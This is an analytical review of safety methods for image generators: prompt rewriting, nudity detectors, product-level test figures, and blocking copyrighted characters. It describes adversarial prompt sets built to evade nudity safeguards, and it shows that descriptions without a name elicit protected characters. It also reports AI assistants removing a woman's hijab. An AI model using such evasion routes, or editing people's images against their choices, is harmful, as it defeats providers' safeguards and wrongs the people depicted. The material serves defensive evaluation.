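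DiSCO uses beam search to build the suffix one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model generates four possible first tokens, and the image model makes a rough draft for each. DiSCO then extends each of the four suffixes by four possible next tokens, drafts all 16 results and keeps the best four. It repeats this until the suffixes are twelve tokens long, which takes $4 + 11 \times 16 = 180$ drafts in total. The image model makes each draft in only four denoising steps, then uses the winning prompt to make one image at full quality.

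DiSCO scores each draft $x$ with CLIP image vectors $g(x)$. At each step it picks eight safe references $x_i^+$ and eight unsafe ones $x_j^-$ at random and calculates

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\cos\bigl(g(x), g(x_i^+)\bigr) - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\cos\bigl(g(x), g(x_j^-)\bigr)\right]$$

A high score means that the draft resembles the safe images more than the unsafe ones.

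The main test ran four sets of adversarial prompts designed to produce nudity on eight systems. Four were undefended models from 2022 to 2024, and four were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with a different internal defense. Rewriting lowered the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%. The rate fell from 42.4% to 26.6% on the undefended models and from 23.4% to 11.1% on the defended ones.

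NudeNet both selects the images for repair and scores the results, so a service that simply blocked every image NudeNet flagged would have an attack success rate of zero in this test, without needing reference images or drafts. DiSCO shows the repaired image without checking it again, so about 19 out of 100 prompts still end in an image that NudeNet would flag.

With DiSCO, about 14 in every 100 prompts end in an image that passes NudeNet instead of a refusal. A provider could keep this benefit, and show no images that NudeNet flags, by running NudeNet once more and refusing whatever still fails. The provider would then refuse 18.8% of prompts instead of 32.9%.

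Some of the repairs didn't need the search. The researchers also tested DiSCO on 340 prompts for which NudeNet had flagged the first Stable Diffusion 1.4 image. NudeNet still flagged 73.2% of the new images when the suffix was produced without any search, and 63.1% after the full search of 180 drafts. So about 27% passed without the search, and the search raised this to 37%. Some of the first images may have been flagged because of chance variation in image generation or a detector error, and those prompts are likely to pass the second time whatever the suffix.

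Some independent evidence suggests that the repairs are real. The search doesn't use NudeNet, so it can't be selecting images because NudeNet misses the nudity in them. In another test, with 931 sexual prompts that an automated evasion method had altered, DiSCO lowered the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that NudeNet flagged from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the share that Q16 flagged from 13.4% to 2.6%.

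The evidence about fidelity is weaker. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues report that the original and extended prompts have similar text embeddings, with cosines between 0.84 and 0.92, but some similarity is expected because the extended prompt contains the whole original. In rare cases, the suffix introduced popular subjects from the training data, such as the Minions cartoon characters, which then dominated the image. For a provider that also forbids copyrighted characters, this would replace one prohibited image with another that NudeNet would not detect.

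### Images, delay and failed attempts

The methods need widely different numbers of images. The times in the table were measured on different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Images drawn per prompt | Reported time | If the last image is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALOR | One, or two if the first fails | 0.6 to 2.5 seconds added per prompt | The user gets the second image, with no further check |
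| IPR | One to four, with a limit of three rewrites | SPOT was 61% faster in Lee and colleagues' test | The user gets the last image, with no check |
| SPOT | 1.78 on average | 0.38 seconds in total on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The user gets the last image, although it failed the check |
| DiSCO | One, or 180 drafts and two full images if the first is flagged | 72 to 140 seconds per flagged prompt | The user gets the repaired image, with no further check |

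SPOT ran on a machine with eight data-center chips, so a user with less hardware might wait longer. SPOT was 22% faster than VALOR in the same test that compared it with IPR.

The average delay from DiSCO depends on how often it runs. If NudeNet flags 0.5% of images, the search adds an average of about a third of a second per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4. But people whose images are flagged wait more than a minute for a picture that normally takes three seconds.

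DiSCO also needs slightly more access than the term "black-box" suggests. It saves time by making drafts in four denoising steps, but a service like GPT Image 2 has no setting for the number of steps, so each draft would be a full image. With 50 steps per draft on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the search took 411 seconds instead of 61. A company that rents an image model would also have to pay for all 180 drafts.

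Image feedback also loses part of one advantage of prompt filters, because the system has to create forbidden images in order to reject them.

None of the four methods refuses when it runs out of attempts. This makes their test results slightly worse and would be a poor choice for a real service. SPOT accepted an image for 96.4% of prompts and returned a rejected one for the other 3.6%. Its inappropriate-content score on CoProV2 was 0.04, so if the two figures describe similar prompts, the rejected images could account for much of the remaining inappropriate content. But the checker is so strict that many of the rejected images may have been acceptable.

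### Rewriting compared with blocking

An example shows what retrying and rewriting each contribute. Suppose a group of prompts produces unsafe images 20% of the time. The image check misses 10% of the unsafe images and wrongly rejects 30% of the safe ones. So on each draw, 2% of the images are unsafe and pass, 56% are safe and pass, and the check rejects 42%. The service may draw up to three times, independently. In the last row, rewriting lowers the risk to 2% from the second draw onward.

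| Policy | User gets an unsafe image | User gets a safe image | User gets a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the first image fails | 2.0% | 56.0% | 42.0% |
| Redraw the same prompt, then refuse | 3.2% | 89.4% | 7.4% |
| Redraw the same prompt, then show the last image | 6.4% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Rewrite and redraw, then refuse | 2.1% | 93.8% | 4.1% |

Redrawing without rewriting gives most users a picture but shows more unsafe images than blocking does, because each draw is another chance for the check to miss an unsafe image. The service does the retrying that a determined user would otherwise have to do. Showing the last image doubles the number of unsafe images. Rewriting keeps the share of unsafe images close to that of blocking and gives almost everyone a picture.

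The table counts any safe picture as a success, but it is harder to judge whether the picture is still what the user wanted. If the rewrite replaces the woman at the window with a lighthouse, the user might have preferred a refusal, which at least makes it clear that the service won't draw what they asked for. The case for rewriting therefore depends on how well it preserves the permitted part of the prompt.

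How much a rewrite helps also depends on who wrote the prompt. Most of DiSCO's test prompts came from automated tools for producing nudity, so there was no real user for the repaired images to satisfy. A person who deliberately asks for a forbidden image probably gains little from a substitute. Rewriting helps most when a harmless prompt happens to produce a forbidden image, or when a request includes one prohibited detail among many permitted ones. In the first case, generating another image from the same prompt is usually enough.

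Blocking prompts has a different drawback, which is that it can also reject harmless ones. The text filter GuardT2I scored 0.09 on I2P, almost as low as IPR, but it refused about a third of the harmless captions in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

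## How nudity is defined, detected and counted

Four papers report how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity or other sexual content when run without safeguards on prompts from the same collection, I2P. The rates range from 9.7% to 63%.

| Paper | Prompts taken from I2P | Images judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Sakurai and colleagues | Ordinary I2P prompts | 9.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Sexual prompts | 32.1% |
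| Huang and colleagues | 300 nudity prompts with a record of producing inappropriate images | 45% |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 sexual prompts | 63% |

The papers used the same image model but different prompts, and they didn't all judge the images the same way. Wu and colleagues, for example, counted an image if either a nudity detector or the broader Q16 classifier flagged it. A nudity score therefore means little unless you know the prompts, the detector and the rule for turning the detector's output into a count.

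### The prompts and the users they stand for

I2P is the closest of the common test sets to everyday use because its 4,703 prompts come from real users, although many are harmless and all date from the early days of Stable Diffusion. Researchers who want a harder test select the worst prompts. Huang and colleagues kept only those with a recorded inappropriateness score of at least 0.5 and sampled 300 of them for nudity. Their sample represents users whose prompts have already produced forbidden pictures, a much smaller group than all users of an image generator.

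A language model wrote the prompts in CoProV2, 8,000 of which are in the test set. The prompts represent users who ask for harmful content fairly directly. Because they cover violence, hate and other subjects as well as nudity, a score on the whole set, such as SPOT's 0.04, doesn't measure nudity alone.

The adversarial collections represent users trying to get past a safeguard. MMA-Diffusion contains 1,000 prompts for nudity. Ring-A-Bell refers to both a method and its prompts, and Huang and colleagues used the method to make their own set from 95 I2P nudity prompts, so two papers reporting results on "Ring-A-Bell" may have tested different prompts. Automated optimization produced the MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell prompts, often as garbled text that few people would type, so they represent a user with technical skill and special tools. Huang and colleagues also made 89 visual synonym prompts,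 which describe nudity in harmless-sounding ordinary language that anyone who can type a sentence could write.

The table shows how often three models without safeguards produced an image that counted as nudity. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 date from 2022 and FLUX.1-dev from 2024.

| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P sample | 45% | 33% | 37% |
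| MMA-Diffusion | 73% | 31% | 39% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 82% | 86% |
| Visual synonyms | 98% | 54% | 85% |

The three models differ by 12 percentage points on I2P but by 42 on MMA-Diffusion, probably because its makers tuned the prompts on an early Stable Diffusion model. A model can therefore score low on an old adversarial set simply because the prompts no longer work as intended. The visual synonyms worked much better on FLUX.1-dev than on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is consistent with the newer model's better handling of ordinary language.

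The smaller sets also leave a lot of room for chance. Huang and colleagues report that their own defense, AEGIS, had a rate of 3% on the visual synonyms, or three images out of 89. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 9%. The next two defenses had rates of 11% and 12% on the same prompts, so the order of the best methods is less certain than it appears.

### How NudeNet works

Most of these papers use NudeNet, a small open-source detector from 2019. It detects individual body parts rather than classifying the whole image. It draws a box around each part and gives the box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The labels distinguish exposed parts from covered ones, so a bare belly and a belly under a shirt get different labels.

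To turn these boxes into a verdict, a researcher has to choose a set $K$ of labels that count as nudity and a threshold $t$. If $s_k(x)$ is the highest confidence that NudeNet gives to label $k$ anywhere in image $x$, or 0 if it finds no such part, the image counts as nudity when

$$\max_{k \in K} s_k(x) > t$$

Adding a label to $K$ or lowering $t$ can raise the number of images counted as nude but never lower it. The detector does not fix either choice. Huang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 and nine labels for exposed body parts: female genitals, male genitals, female breasts, male breasts, buttocks, anus, feet, armpits and belly.

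The painting of the woman reading by the window shows the effect the choice can have. The confidence scores below are invented. The narrow rule counts only genitals, the anus and female breasts.

| Picture | What NudeNet reports | Nine labels, threshold 0.5 | Narrow rule, threshold 0.5 | Narrow rule, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman is nude | Breast 0.81, belly 0.77 | Nudity | Nudity | Nudity |
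| The woman is nude but half in shadow | Breast 0.38 | Not nudity | Not nudity | Nudity |
| The woman is nude and seen from behind | Buttocks 0.84 | Nudity | Not nudity | Not nudity |
| The woman wears a sleeveless dress and stretches | Armpit 0.72 | Nudity | Not nudity | Not nudity |

Under the nine-label rule, a rewriter that replaced nudity with a summer dress could still fail the test because the image shows an armpit or feet in sandals. The narrow rule avoids that mistake but misses nude figures seen from behind. Lowering the threshold catches nude figures in shadow but also causes more false alarms in other images.

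### What the nine labels counted

Huang and colleagues published the number of detections for each label, which shows what their nudity rates consist of. The counts below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards.

| Prompt set | All nine labels | Belly, feet or armpits | Buttocks or male breasts | Genitals, anus or female breasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual synonyms | 252 | 130 | 11 | 111 |
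| I2P sample | 313 | 147 | 31 | 135 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 348 | 155 | 17 | 176 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,876 | 678 | 484 | 714 |

On the visual synonym prompts, more than half of the 252 detections were bellies, feet or armpits. The narrow rule would leave 111, or 44%.

The share of images that count as nudity would probably fall by less, because the 252 detections came from about 87 images, or nearly three per image. A picture with bare breasts often shows a bare belly too, and it counts under either rule. The published counts don't show how the 111 detections were spread over the images, so the rate under the narrow rule could be slightly or far below 98%.

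For defended models, the choice of rule can matter much more. AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder, and CAD, which switches off parts of the image generator, both had an attack success rate of 8% on MMA-Diffusion. Of the 79 detections counted against AdvUnlearn, 77 were armpits, one was a belly and one was male genitals. Of the 97 counted against CAD, 72 were genitals or female breasts.

The rule can also reverse a ranking. On the I2P sample, the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers denoising away from unsafe content, had an attack success rate of 24%. SafeGen, which retrains part of the generator, had a lower rate of 16%, but its images contained 49 exposed genitals or female breasts, compared with 31 for Safe Latent Diffusion.

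Counting detections instead of images can make a model look worse even when fewer of its images contain nudity. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had more detections than version 1.4 (422 against 348), although a smaller share of its images counted as nudity (82% against 94%). It also had fewer detections of exposed genitals and female breasts (135 against 176). The total rose mainly because detections of feet went from 17 to 101. A single picture of a crowded beach could also add dozens of detections, so a count of images better measures how often a user would see something forbidden.

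The broad rule may suit a provider that wants no suggestive pictures and so cares about the amount of bare skin. Because the rule includes bellies, it will also catch some images in which NudeNet has missed a breast. Huang and colleagues say they aim to cover both explicit nudity and extensive body exposure. But a defense can score better on a test that counts skin by removing skin that nobody objects to. A paper can avoid the dispute by publishing which labels exceeded the threshold for each image, so that readers can apply their own provider's rule.

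A defense can also do well on any of these rules by ruining the picture, because a detector can't find a body in an unrecognizable image. To check that AEGIS acted on the right parts of the image model, Huang and colleagues applied the same intervention to randomly chosen parts. NudeNet then found nudity in at most 1% of the images on all four prompt sets, slightly better than AEGIS itself. But the FID on harmless captions rose from about 69 to 260, which the researchers describe as a collapse of the model.

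### Cases where body parts are the wrong measure

NudeNet can correctly detect what an image shows without establishing whether the image breaks a provider's rules. A drawing that teaches breast self-examination shows exposed breasts, as can a photograph of a Renaissance painting. If the provider allows medical and artistic nudity, flagging these images is a false alarm. Raising the detection threshold wouldn't help, because clear medical illustrations may get the highest confidence scores. NudeNet can also miss an image that the provider forbids, such as one of two people having sex under a sheet with none of the listed body parts visible.

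The labels don't record what separates these cases, such as the picture's purpose, the pose and whether the person is real. A vision-language model given a written policy can consider some of these factors. Its verdict depends on the policy's wording, but the policy can address medicine and art.

A fixed list of body parts also doesn't account for what people choose to cover. In an experiment that the Guardian reported in October 2026, AI assistants removed a hijab from a picture but refused to remove a dress. Hair isn't among the nine labels, so a nudity score based on them would treat the first edit as harmless. Yet removing a woman's hijab from her picture overrides her choice to cover her hair, much as removing her dress would override her choice to wear it. The broad rule is no better than the narrow one here, because it would also pass the picture without the hijab, but would count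 a picture of a woman who chose to wear a sari that leaves her midriff bare.

If the harm lies in undressing someone against her will, a detector needs to compare the picture before and after the edit. Checking only the finished image can't show whether a bare head or a bare shoulder was there from the start. OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5 analyze the uploaded picture and the prompt together to look for malicious edits, which at least makes a rule based on that comparison possible. OpenAI also lists sexual deepfakes of real people among the risks that grew with the model's greater realism. A picture generated from text alone has no earlier version to compare, and whether the person is real matters more.

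Tests should also include prompts for pictures that resemble nudity without showing any. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write five such prompts, including one for beige shapewear on a headless mannequin, and used CLIP scores to measure how well the images matched them. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 33.12. Three defenses with low nudity rates, AdvUnlearn, CAD and Receler, scored between 30.7 and 31.4, and the sample images show some defenses distorting the harmless objects. AEGIS scored 35.32, higher than the undefended model. Suppressing nudity alone can't easily explain that improvement, and with only five prompts it may be chance. A larger set of such prompts would be useful alongside every nudity test, because it would measure the damage to harmless images that the broad counting rule encourages.

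### How far detectors agree with people

The September 2026 paper *RISE* reports that, on current commercial systems, NudeNet found 5% to 24% of the violations that people confirmed. With recall that low, a nudity rate measured by NudeNet can be far from the true rate.

If a share $p$ of images really breaks the rules, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the measured share is

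$$m = rp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose NudeNet flags 1% of a system's images, with no false alarms. The true rate of nudity is then about 4% if NudeNet's recall is 24%, and 20% if its recall is 5%.

The detector would rank systems correctly if its recall were the same for all of them, but a range from 5% to 24% is wide enough to reverse the order. If recall were 24% for a system that breaks the rules in 10% of its images and 5% for one that breaks them in 20%, the measured rates would be 2.4% and 1%. The second system would appear safer even though it breaks the rules twice as often.

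A detector that works well on an open model may do much worse on a commercial product, because the product's own checks have already removed the images that are easiest to recognize. Suppose an image model makes 100 forbidden pictures, 80 easy to recognize and 20 hard, and a detector finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Its recall is 74%. If the product's image check first removes 95% of the easy pictures and 20% of the hard ones, four easy pictures and 16 hard ones remain. The same detector finds only about five of these 20, a recall of 26%. Recall measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore shouldn't be used to correct a figure for ChatGPT.

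The same reasoning applies to research on rewriting. If a rewriter removes plain nudity and leaves the less obvious kind, the detector will miss a larger share of the nudity after rewriting than before, and the improvement will look larger than it was. DiSCO and SPOT both rely partly on NudeNet for their results. Having people label a sample of the rewritten images would show how much of the improvement is real.

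False alarms have the opposite effect, and they matter most for the best defenses. When a defense has removed nearly all the nudity, $p$ is close to zero and $m$ is close to $f$. The score then mainly measures how often the detector is wrong, or how often it correctly finds something the provider doesn't forbid, such as the armpits in AdvUnlearn. A further drop in the score may only mean that the model produces fewer pictures of people in T-shirts, rather than less nudity.

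Newer detectors can catch more. In the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o caught about twenty times as many forbidden images as OpenAI's moderation service, so the choice of detector alone can change a measured rate about twentyfold. The comparison dates from 2025 and covers several kinds of forbidden content, so it doesn't show what share of nude images a current system would catch.

Human labels are imperfect too. DiSCO's three annotators disagreed on about a fifth of the reference images that none of them had marked as uncertain, presumably the borderline ones. A detector's measured recall depends on whether the test includes such images and whether one vote or a majority is needed to label an image a violation. A test that includes only images on which all annotators agree will make the detector look better than it would be in use.

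### Measuring a whole product

A provider can test its service from end to end by submitting prompts and recording what a user would have received. This measures all the safeguards together, including any that an outsider can't see. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives such results for prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images. It covers two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and uses ChatGPT Images 2.0 for comparison. For sexual content, OpenAI reports:

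| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image that would have been shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

Sunburst avoids nudity mostly by blocking prompts. For violence, by contrast, it gave a safe image for 83.1% of the prompts and blocked 16.3%. Part of the difference may be that a battle scene can be shown without gore, while little is left of a request for pornography once the sexual content is removed. But Sunburst could also have blocked prompts that would have led to a permitted image, and the test doesn't count that as a mistake.

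The card's 89.1% combines requests blocked for their wording with those blocked after the image was generated, and the card doesn't give a figure for each. The evaluation of ChatGPT Images 2.0 compared the prompt layer with the image layer, but only for all forbidden content together.

The card's middle column is labeled "Unsafe Generation Blocked", which is slightly misleading. OpenAI defines it to include every prompt that the safeguards blocked and that produced no image for the user. If a prompt check stopped the request, no image was generated, and the image might have been safe. So the figures don't mean that the model would have drawn forbidden images for 89.6% of the prompts without safeguards.

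The percentages fit a test of 193 sexual prompts. If so, Sunburst's 0.52% was one image, Flare's 1.04% was two and the older model's 2.07% was four. A 95% confidence interval for one image in 193 runs from about 0.1% to 2.9%. OpenAI compared the models prompt by prompt with a statistical test and found no significant difference in how often they showed unsafe images, for sexual content or any other category. Sunburst may well be safer than the older model, but a difference of three images is weak evidence for that.

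OpenAI used an automated evaluation and acknowledges that its labels may be wrong. With so few unsafe images, these errors could matter a lot. If the grader found only half of the forbidden images that got through, the true rate would be about 1% instead of 0.5%. The grader is likely to miss the same kinds of images as the safeguards, because an image that gets past one automated check is more likely to get past another. To find these errors, people would have to look at a sample of the images that passed, and the card reports no such check for these results.

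In the card, OpenAI also says it moved from matching images against a list of categories to evaluating the risk of real harm from what the product shows. For nudity, this could mean giving less weight to a bare body in a medical drawing and more to a sexual picture of a real person. This approach should fit the policy's purpose better than counting body parts. It is also harder for outsiders to reproduce, because the card doesn't define in detail what counted as an unsafe sexual image, whereas NudeNet and its nine labels are public.

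OpenAI warns that the test prompts don't represent what users normally ask for. The figures therefore don't give the share of all images that break the rules, which must be much lower. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were creating 4 billion images a week with its products when that version came out in November. Even if only one in a million were a sexual image that the safeguards should have stopped, there would be 4,000 of them every week.

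Confirming a rate that low would take a very large sample. If reviewers found no violation in three million randomly chosen images, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in a million. No one is likely to examine that many images by hand. An automated detector could check them all, but even with a false positive rate of 0.1% it would flag about 3,000 harmless images, and people would have to search those for the two or three real violations.

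## Copyrighted characters: resemblance without the name

A nudity detector can work from a short list of body parts, but no such list exists for characters. A studio owns a recognizable figure, which can appear in any pose, setting or medium. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) gives the example of a model whose training images show a character only standing. If the model draws the character dancing, the picture matches no training image but can still infringe. A checker therefore has to recognize the character rather than only compare new pictures with training images.

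Filtering names catches the most direct requests, and a keyword list stopped nearly all the cartoon-character prompts in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. But an image model can also draw a character from ordinary words. It learns from captioned pictures, and the caption of a Mario picture may mention a plumber or a video game as well as his name. If most of the pictures captioned with those words show Mario, the model will tend to draw him when a user types them.

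A text-to-image model can produce a known character from a description or a few associated words, without the character's name. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this indirect anchoring in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*. In their main example, the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. A user who types those words may want Mario or may want a plumber for a game of their own.

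### Why no score can settle infringement

In many countries, courts decide whether a character infringes partly by asking whether it is substantially similar to the protected one. They look at the distinctive features that together make up the character. A stout plumber with a red cap, blue overalls and a bushy mustache would probably count as Mario, though the red cap alone would not be enough.

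As He and colleagues explained in 2024, the original Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* had entered the public domain, but a later design with white gloves had not. Adding gloves to a lawful picture of the mouse might therefore make it infringing, yet would barely change an automatic similarity score. Which details infringe also changes over time, as copyright in later versions expires.

The law also differs between countries, and a court may consider facts that aren't in the picture, such as whether the user had a license. He and colleagues therefore ask whether a generated character is similar enough for a viewer to recognize it as an existing one, instead of trying to measure infringement. Such similarity makes infringement more likely in many jurisdictions but doesn't prove it.

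### How He and colleagues tested it

The researchers chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Doraemon. They ran most of their tests on Playground v2.5, an open image model from 2024. If $I_C$ is the image the model makes for character $C$, the detection count is

$$\mathrm{DETECT} = \sum_{C} d(C, I_C)$$

where $d$ is 1 if a detector finds the character in the image and 0 if it doesn't. The count runs from 0 to 50, and lower is better. The researchers ran each setup three times and averaged the counts.

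The detector was GPT-4V, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. To check it, six of the researchers labeled 200 images, and GPT-4V agreed with their majority verdict 82.5% of the time. It was less accurate, at 69%, when asked about a particular character than when asked whether the image contained any copyrighted character. Naming the character in the question may have made it more likely to report a resemblance. On 50 other characters, its accuracy with the general question was 80%.

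He et al. concluded that GPT-4V's errors in detecting characters don't change the ranking of the methods, but the errors may make all the counts too low. In one test with strong safeguards, GPT-4V detected fewer than two characters in 50 images, so its false alarm rate there was at most about 3%. If the rate was similar on the 200 images labeled by people, most of GPT-4V's 35 disagreements with the human labels were characters it had missed.

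The second measure is a consistency score. For each character, the researchers chose a general description $s(C)$, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. A separate model then estimated the probability that the image shows it:

$$\mathrm{CONS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{C} P\bigl(\text{yes} \mid I_C,\, s(C)\bigr)$$

A generator that drew the same unrelated image for every prompt would get a low consistency score. For reference, Playground scored about 0.74 when prompted with the characters' names and 0.33 when prompted with the same names with three letters replaced at random.

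### Characters from ordinary words

Playground produced about 30 of the 50 characters when prompted with their names. It apparently couldn't draw the others reliably, so the baseline for judging the safeguards is about 30.

Descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name produced about 24 characters, nearly as many as prompts that included it. Lists of five words that often appear with a character's name in image captions did almost as well as the long descriptions, and lists of twenty did better. Caption words usually worked better than words from collections of ordinary text, which supports the idea that the model learned the associations from captions.

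Misspelled names worked much less well. Replacing one random letter in each name reduced the count to 8, and replacing three reduced it to 1. On this model, a blocklist that also caught misspellings would therefore have blocked many prompts that wouldn't have produced the character and missed descriptions that would have. Newer image models may be less sensitive to typing errors.

DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named a character, but He and colleagues found that some descriptions still produced recognizable ones.

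### Rewriting and negative prompts

The researchers tested rewriting by giving GPT-4 a version of the instructions that ChatGPT appeared to use when it wrote prompts for DALL·E 3. They then added negative prompts, which tell the image model what to avoid. The table shows the results on Playground for selected negative prompts. The associated words come from image captions, and the last row also includes five words that the model's text encoder places close to the character's name.

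| Negative prompt | Characters detected, name as prompt | Consistency, name as prompt | Characters detected, rewritten prompt | Consistency, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" and five associated words | 27.3 | 0.73 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 0.81 |
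| The name and five associated words | 20.7 | 0.75 | 5.0 | 0.81 |
| The name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 0.72 | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone removed just over half of the characters, and the strongest negative prompt alone removed about a third. Using both left only about four characters. About ten would have remained if each method had removed the same proportion as it did alone, so the two methods reinforce each other.

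The way negative prompts work suggests why. At each denoising step, the model estimates the noise in the unfinished image $x$ twice, once using the prompt $c$ and once using the negative prompt $n$. It combines the estimates as

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon(x, n) + w\,\bigl(\varepsilon(x, c) - \varepsilon(x, n)\bigr)$$

where $w$ is the guidance scale, which was 3 in this test. If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the two estimates are equal and the bracket is zero. What remains is the ordinary estimate for "Mario", so the model still draws him, only with weaker guidance. After rewriting, the prompt no longer contains the name, and the negative prompt can push the image away from it.

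Using "copyrighted character" as a negative prompt didn't help, presumably because the phrase doesn't correspond to any particular look. The negative prompt has to specify which character to avoid.

The combination also worked on three other image models from 2023. The number of detected characters fell from 25–34 to 2–5, and consistency stayed the same or rose slightly. It worked less well on a video model, where the count fell from 28 to 11.

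He and colleagues attribute the rise in consistency from 0.75 to about 0.81 to the extra detail in the rewritten prompts. A name alone is a poor prompt if the model hasn't learned the character, whereas a rewrite can describe a cartoon mouse in terms the model has learned. The rise doesn't mean that users would prefer the substitutes to the real characters, because the score measures only whether the picture matches a general description. A picture of a different video game plumber could score well even if the user wanted Mario on a birthday card.

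### Why rewriting often fails

In a published example, GPT-4 rewrote the prompt "Mario" as a description of a middle-aged man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a robust build, a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy mustache and a red cap. The rewrite omits the name but is nearly a list of the features that make Mario recognizable. A rewriter that is faithful to the request will tend to keep these features, which the image model associates with the character.

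He and colleagues looked for this effect by counting how many of each character's top five associated words appeared in the rewrites. Rewrites that still produced the character averaged 0.667 of these words each, compared with 0.387 for those that didn't. The difference is in the expected direction, but these words can't be the whole explanation, because an average of 0.667 means that at least a third of the rewrites that produced the character contained none of them. In those cases, other words or the description as a whole must have been enough.

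A second test also suggests that careful word choice has limits. The researchers generated 100 rewrites for each character and ranked them by how close the text encoder placed them to the character's name. The closest rewrites produced 20 characters. The most distant still produced 12, nearly as many as the 14 from ordinary rewriting.

Part of the problem was that GPT-4 didn't follow its instructions, which were to avoid describing copyrighted characters even indirectly and to describe a specific different character, for example one with a different color or hairstyle. The Mario rewrite broke both instructions. A newer language model would probably follow them better. In Sakurai and colleagues' 2026 test, GPT-4o-mini removed a much larger share of the forbidden characters, though the characters and image model were different.

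A good rewrite would keep the character's role and change the look. For the prompt "videogame, plumber", it could describe a tall woman with gray hair and green coveralls who carries a wrench. This fits the prompt and shares almost nothing with Mario except the job. If the user asks for Mario by name, each distinctive feature the rewriter changes makes the picture safer but less like what the user wanted.

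### Using the remedy without access to the model

He and colleagues recommend combining rewriting with negative prompts, but a company with only black-box access often can't use them. DALL·E 3 didn't let customers set a negative prompt, and the settings OpenAI lists for its successor, GPT Image 2, don't include one either. For such a company, the relevant result is the 14 characters that remained after rewriting alone.

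Excluding a feature in the prompt itself, as in "a plumber without a red cap", works poorly because image models handle negation badly.

Even a company that can set negative prompts first has to work out which character to exclude. In the main tests, the researchers assumed the service already knew. They then tried two ways of detecting descriptions of copyrighted characters, using 200 such descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts. A language model that was asked whether the text resembled any copyrighted character caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. A search for similar texts in a database of character descriptions caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 4.4%, but its closest match also identifies the character.

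If 1% of the prompts on a service described a copyrighted character, only about 22% of the prompts the language model flagged would actually describe one. That would be a serious problem for a filter that refuses flagged prompts. It matters less if the service only adds a character's name to the negative prompt, since steering a landscape away from Mario should hardly change the image. He et al. didn't test this, because they measured consistency only on prompts about characters.

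Negative prompts also help when the user describes a character without naming it. With 60-word descriptions as prompts and no rewriting, adding the character's name to the negative prompt reduced the detection count from 21 to about 10, while consistency stayed at 0.78. Negative prompts work well here because they contain different words from the user's prompt.

A company with only black-box access to a model can still check the finished image. *CopyJudge*, from 2025, uses a vision-language model to score how similar the generated picture is to a picture of the protected work. If the score is above a threshold, a second model rewrites the prompt using both pictures and the first model's assessment, so it can remove details that are still in the image, such as the red cap. The method needs a reference picture for every character, so it can't protect a character the provider doesn't know about.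 The rewriting also stops after a set number of rounds, even if the last picture hasn't passed the check.

### Newer detectors and tests

The detectors used for such checks also wrongly flag images that don't infringe. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) reports results for five characters, using a vision-language model with a tool that separates figures from the background. Some of the test images came from prompts that described a similar character without naming the original. Precision is the share of flagged images that the test's labels mark as infringing.

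| Character | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Iron Man | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Super Mario | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Batman | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Superman | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The detector found most of the infringing pictures but also flagged many acceptable ones. For Spider-Man, a service using it would block three acceptable pictures for every two infringing ones. The task is difficult because a few details can determine whether a superhero in a red and blue suit is a new character or an existing one. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better.

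A test from September 2026 measures this kind of mistake on the prompt side. *InGuard* treats five characters as forbidden: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants. It also includes three kinds of prompt that a filter should let through. Some are for other copyrighted characters, such as Luffy from *One Piece*. Others are for a companion from the same series, such as SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star. The rest describe lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal without ears, which resembles Doraemon.

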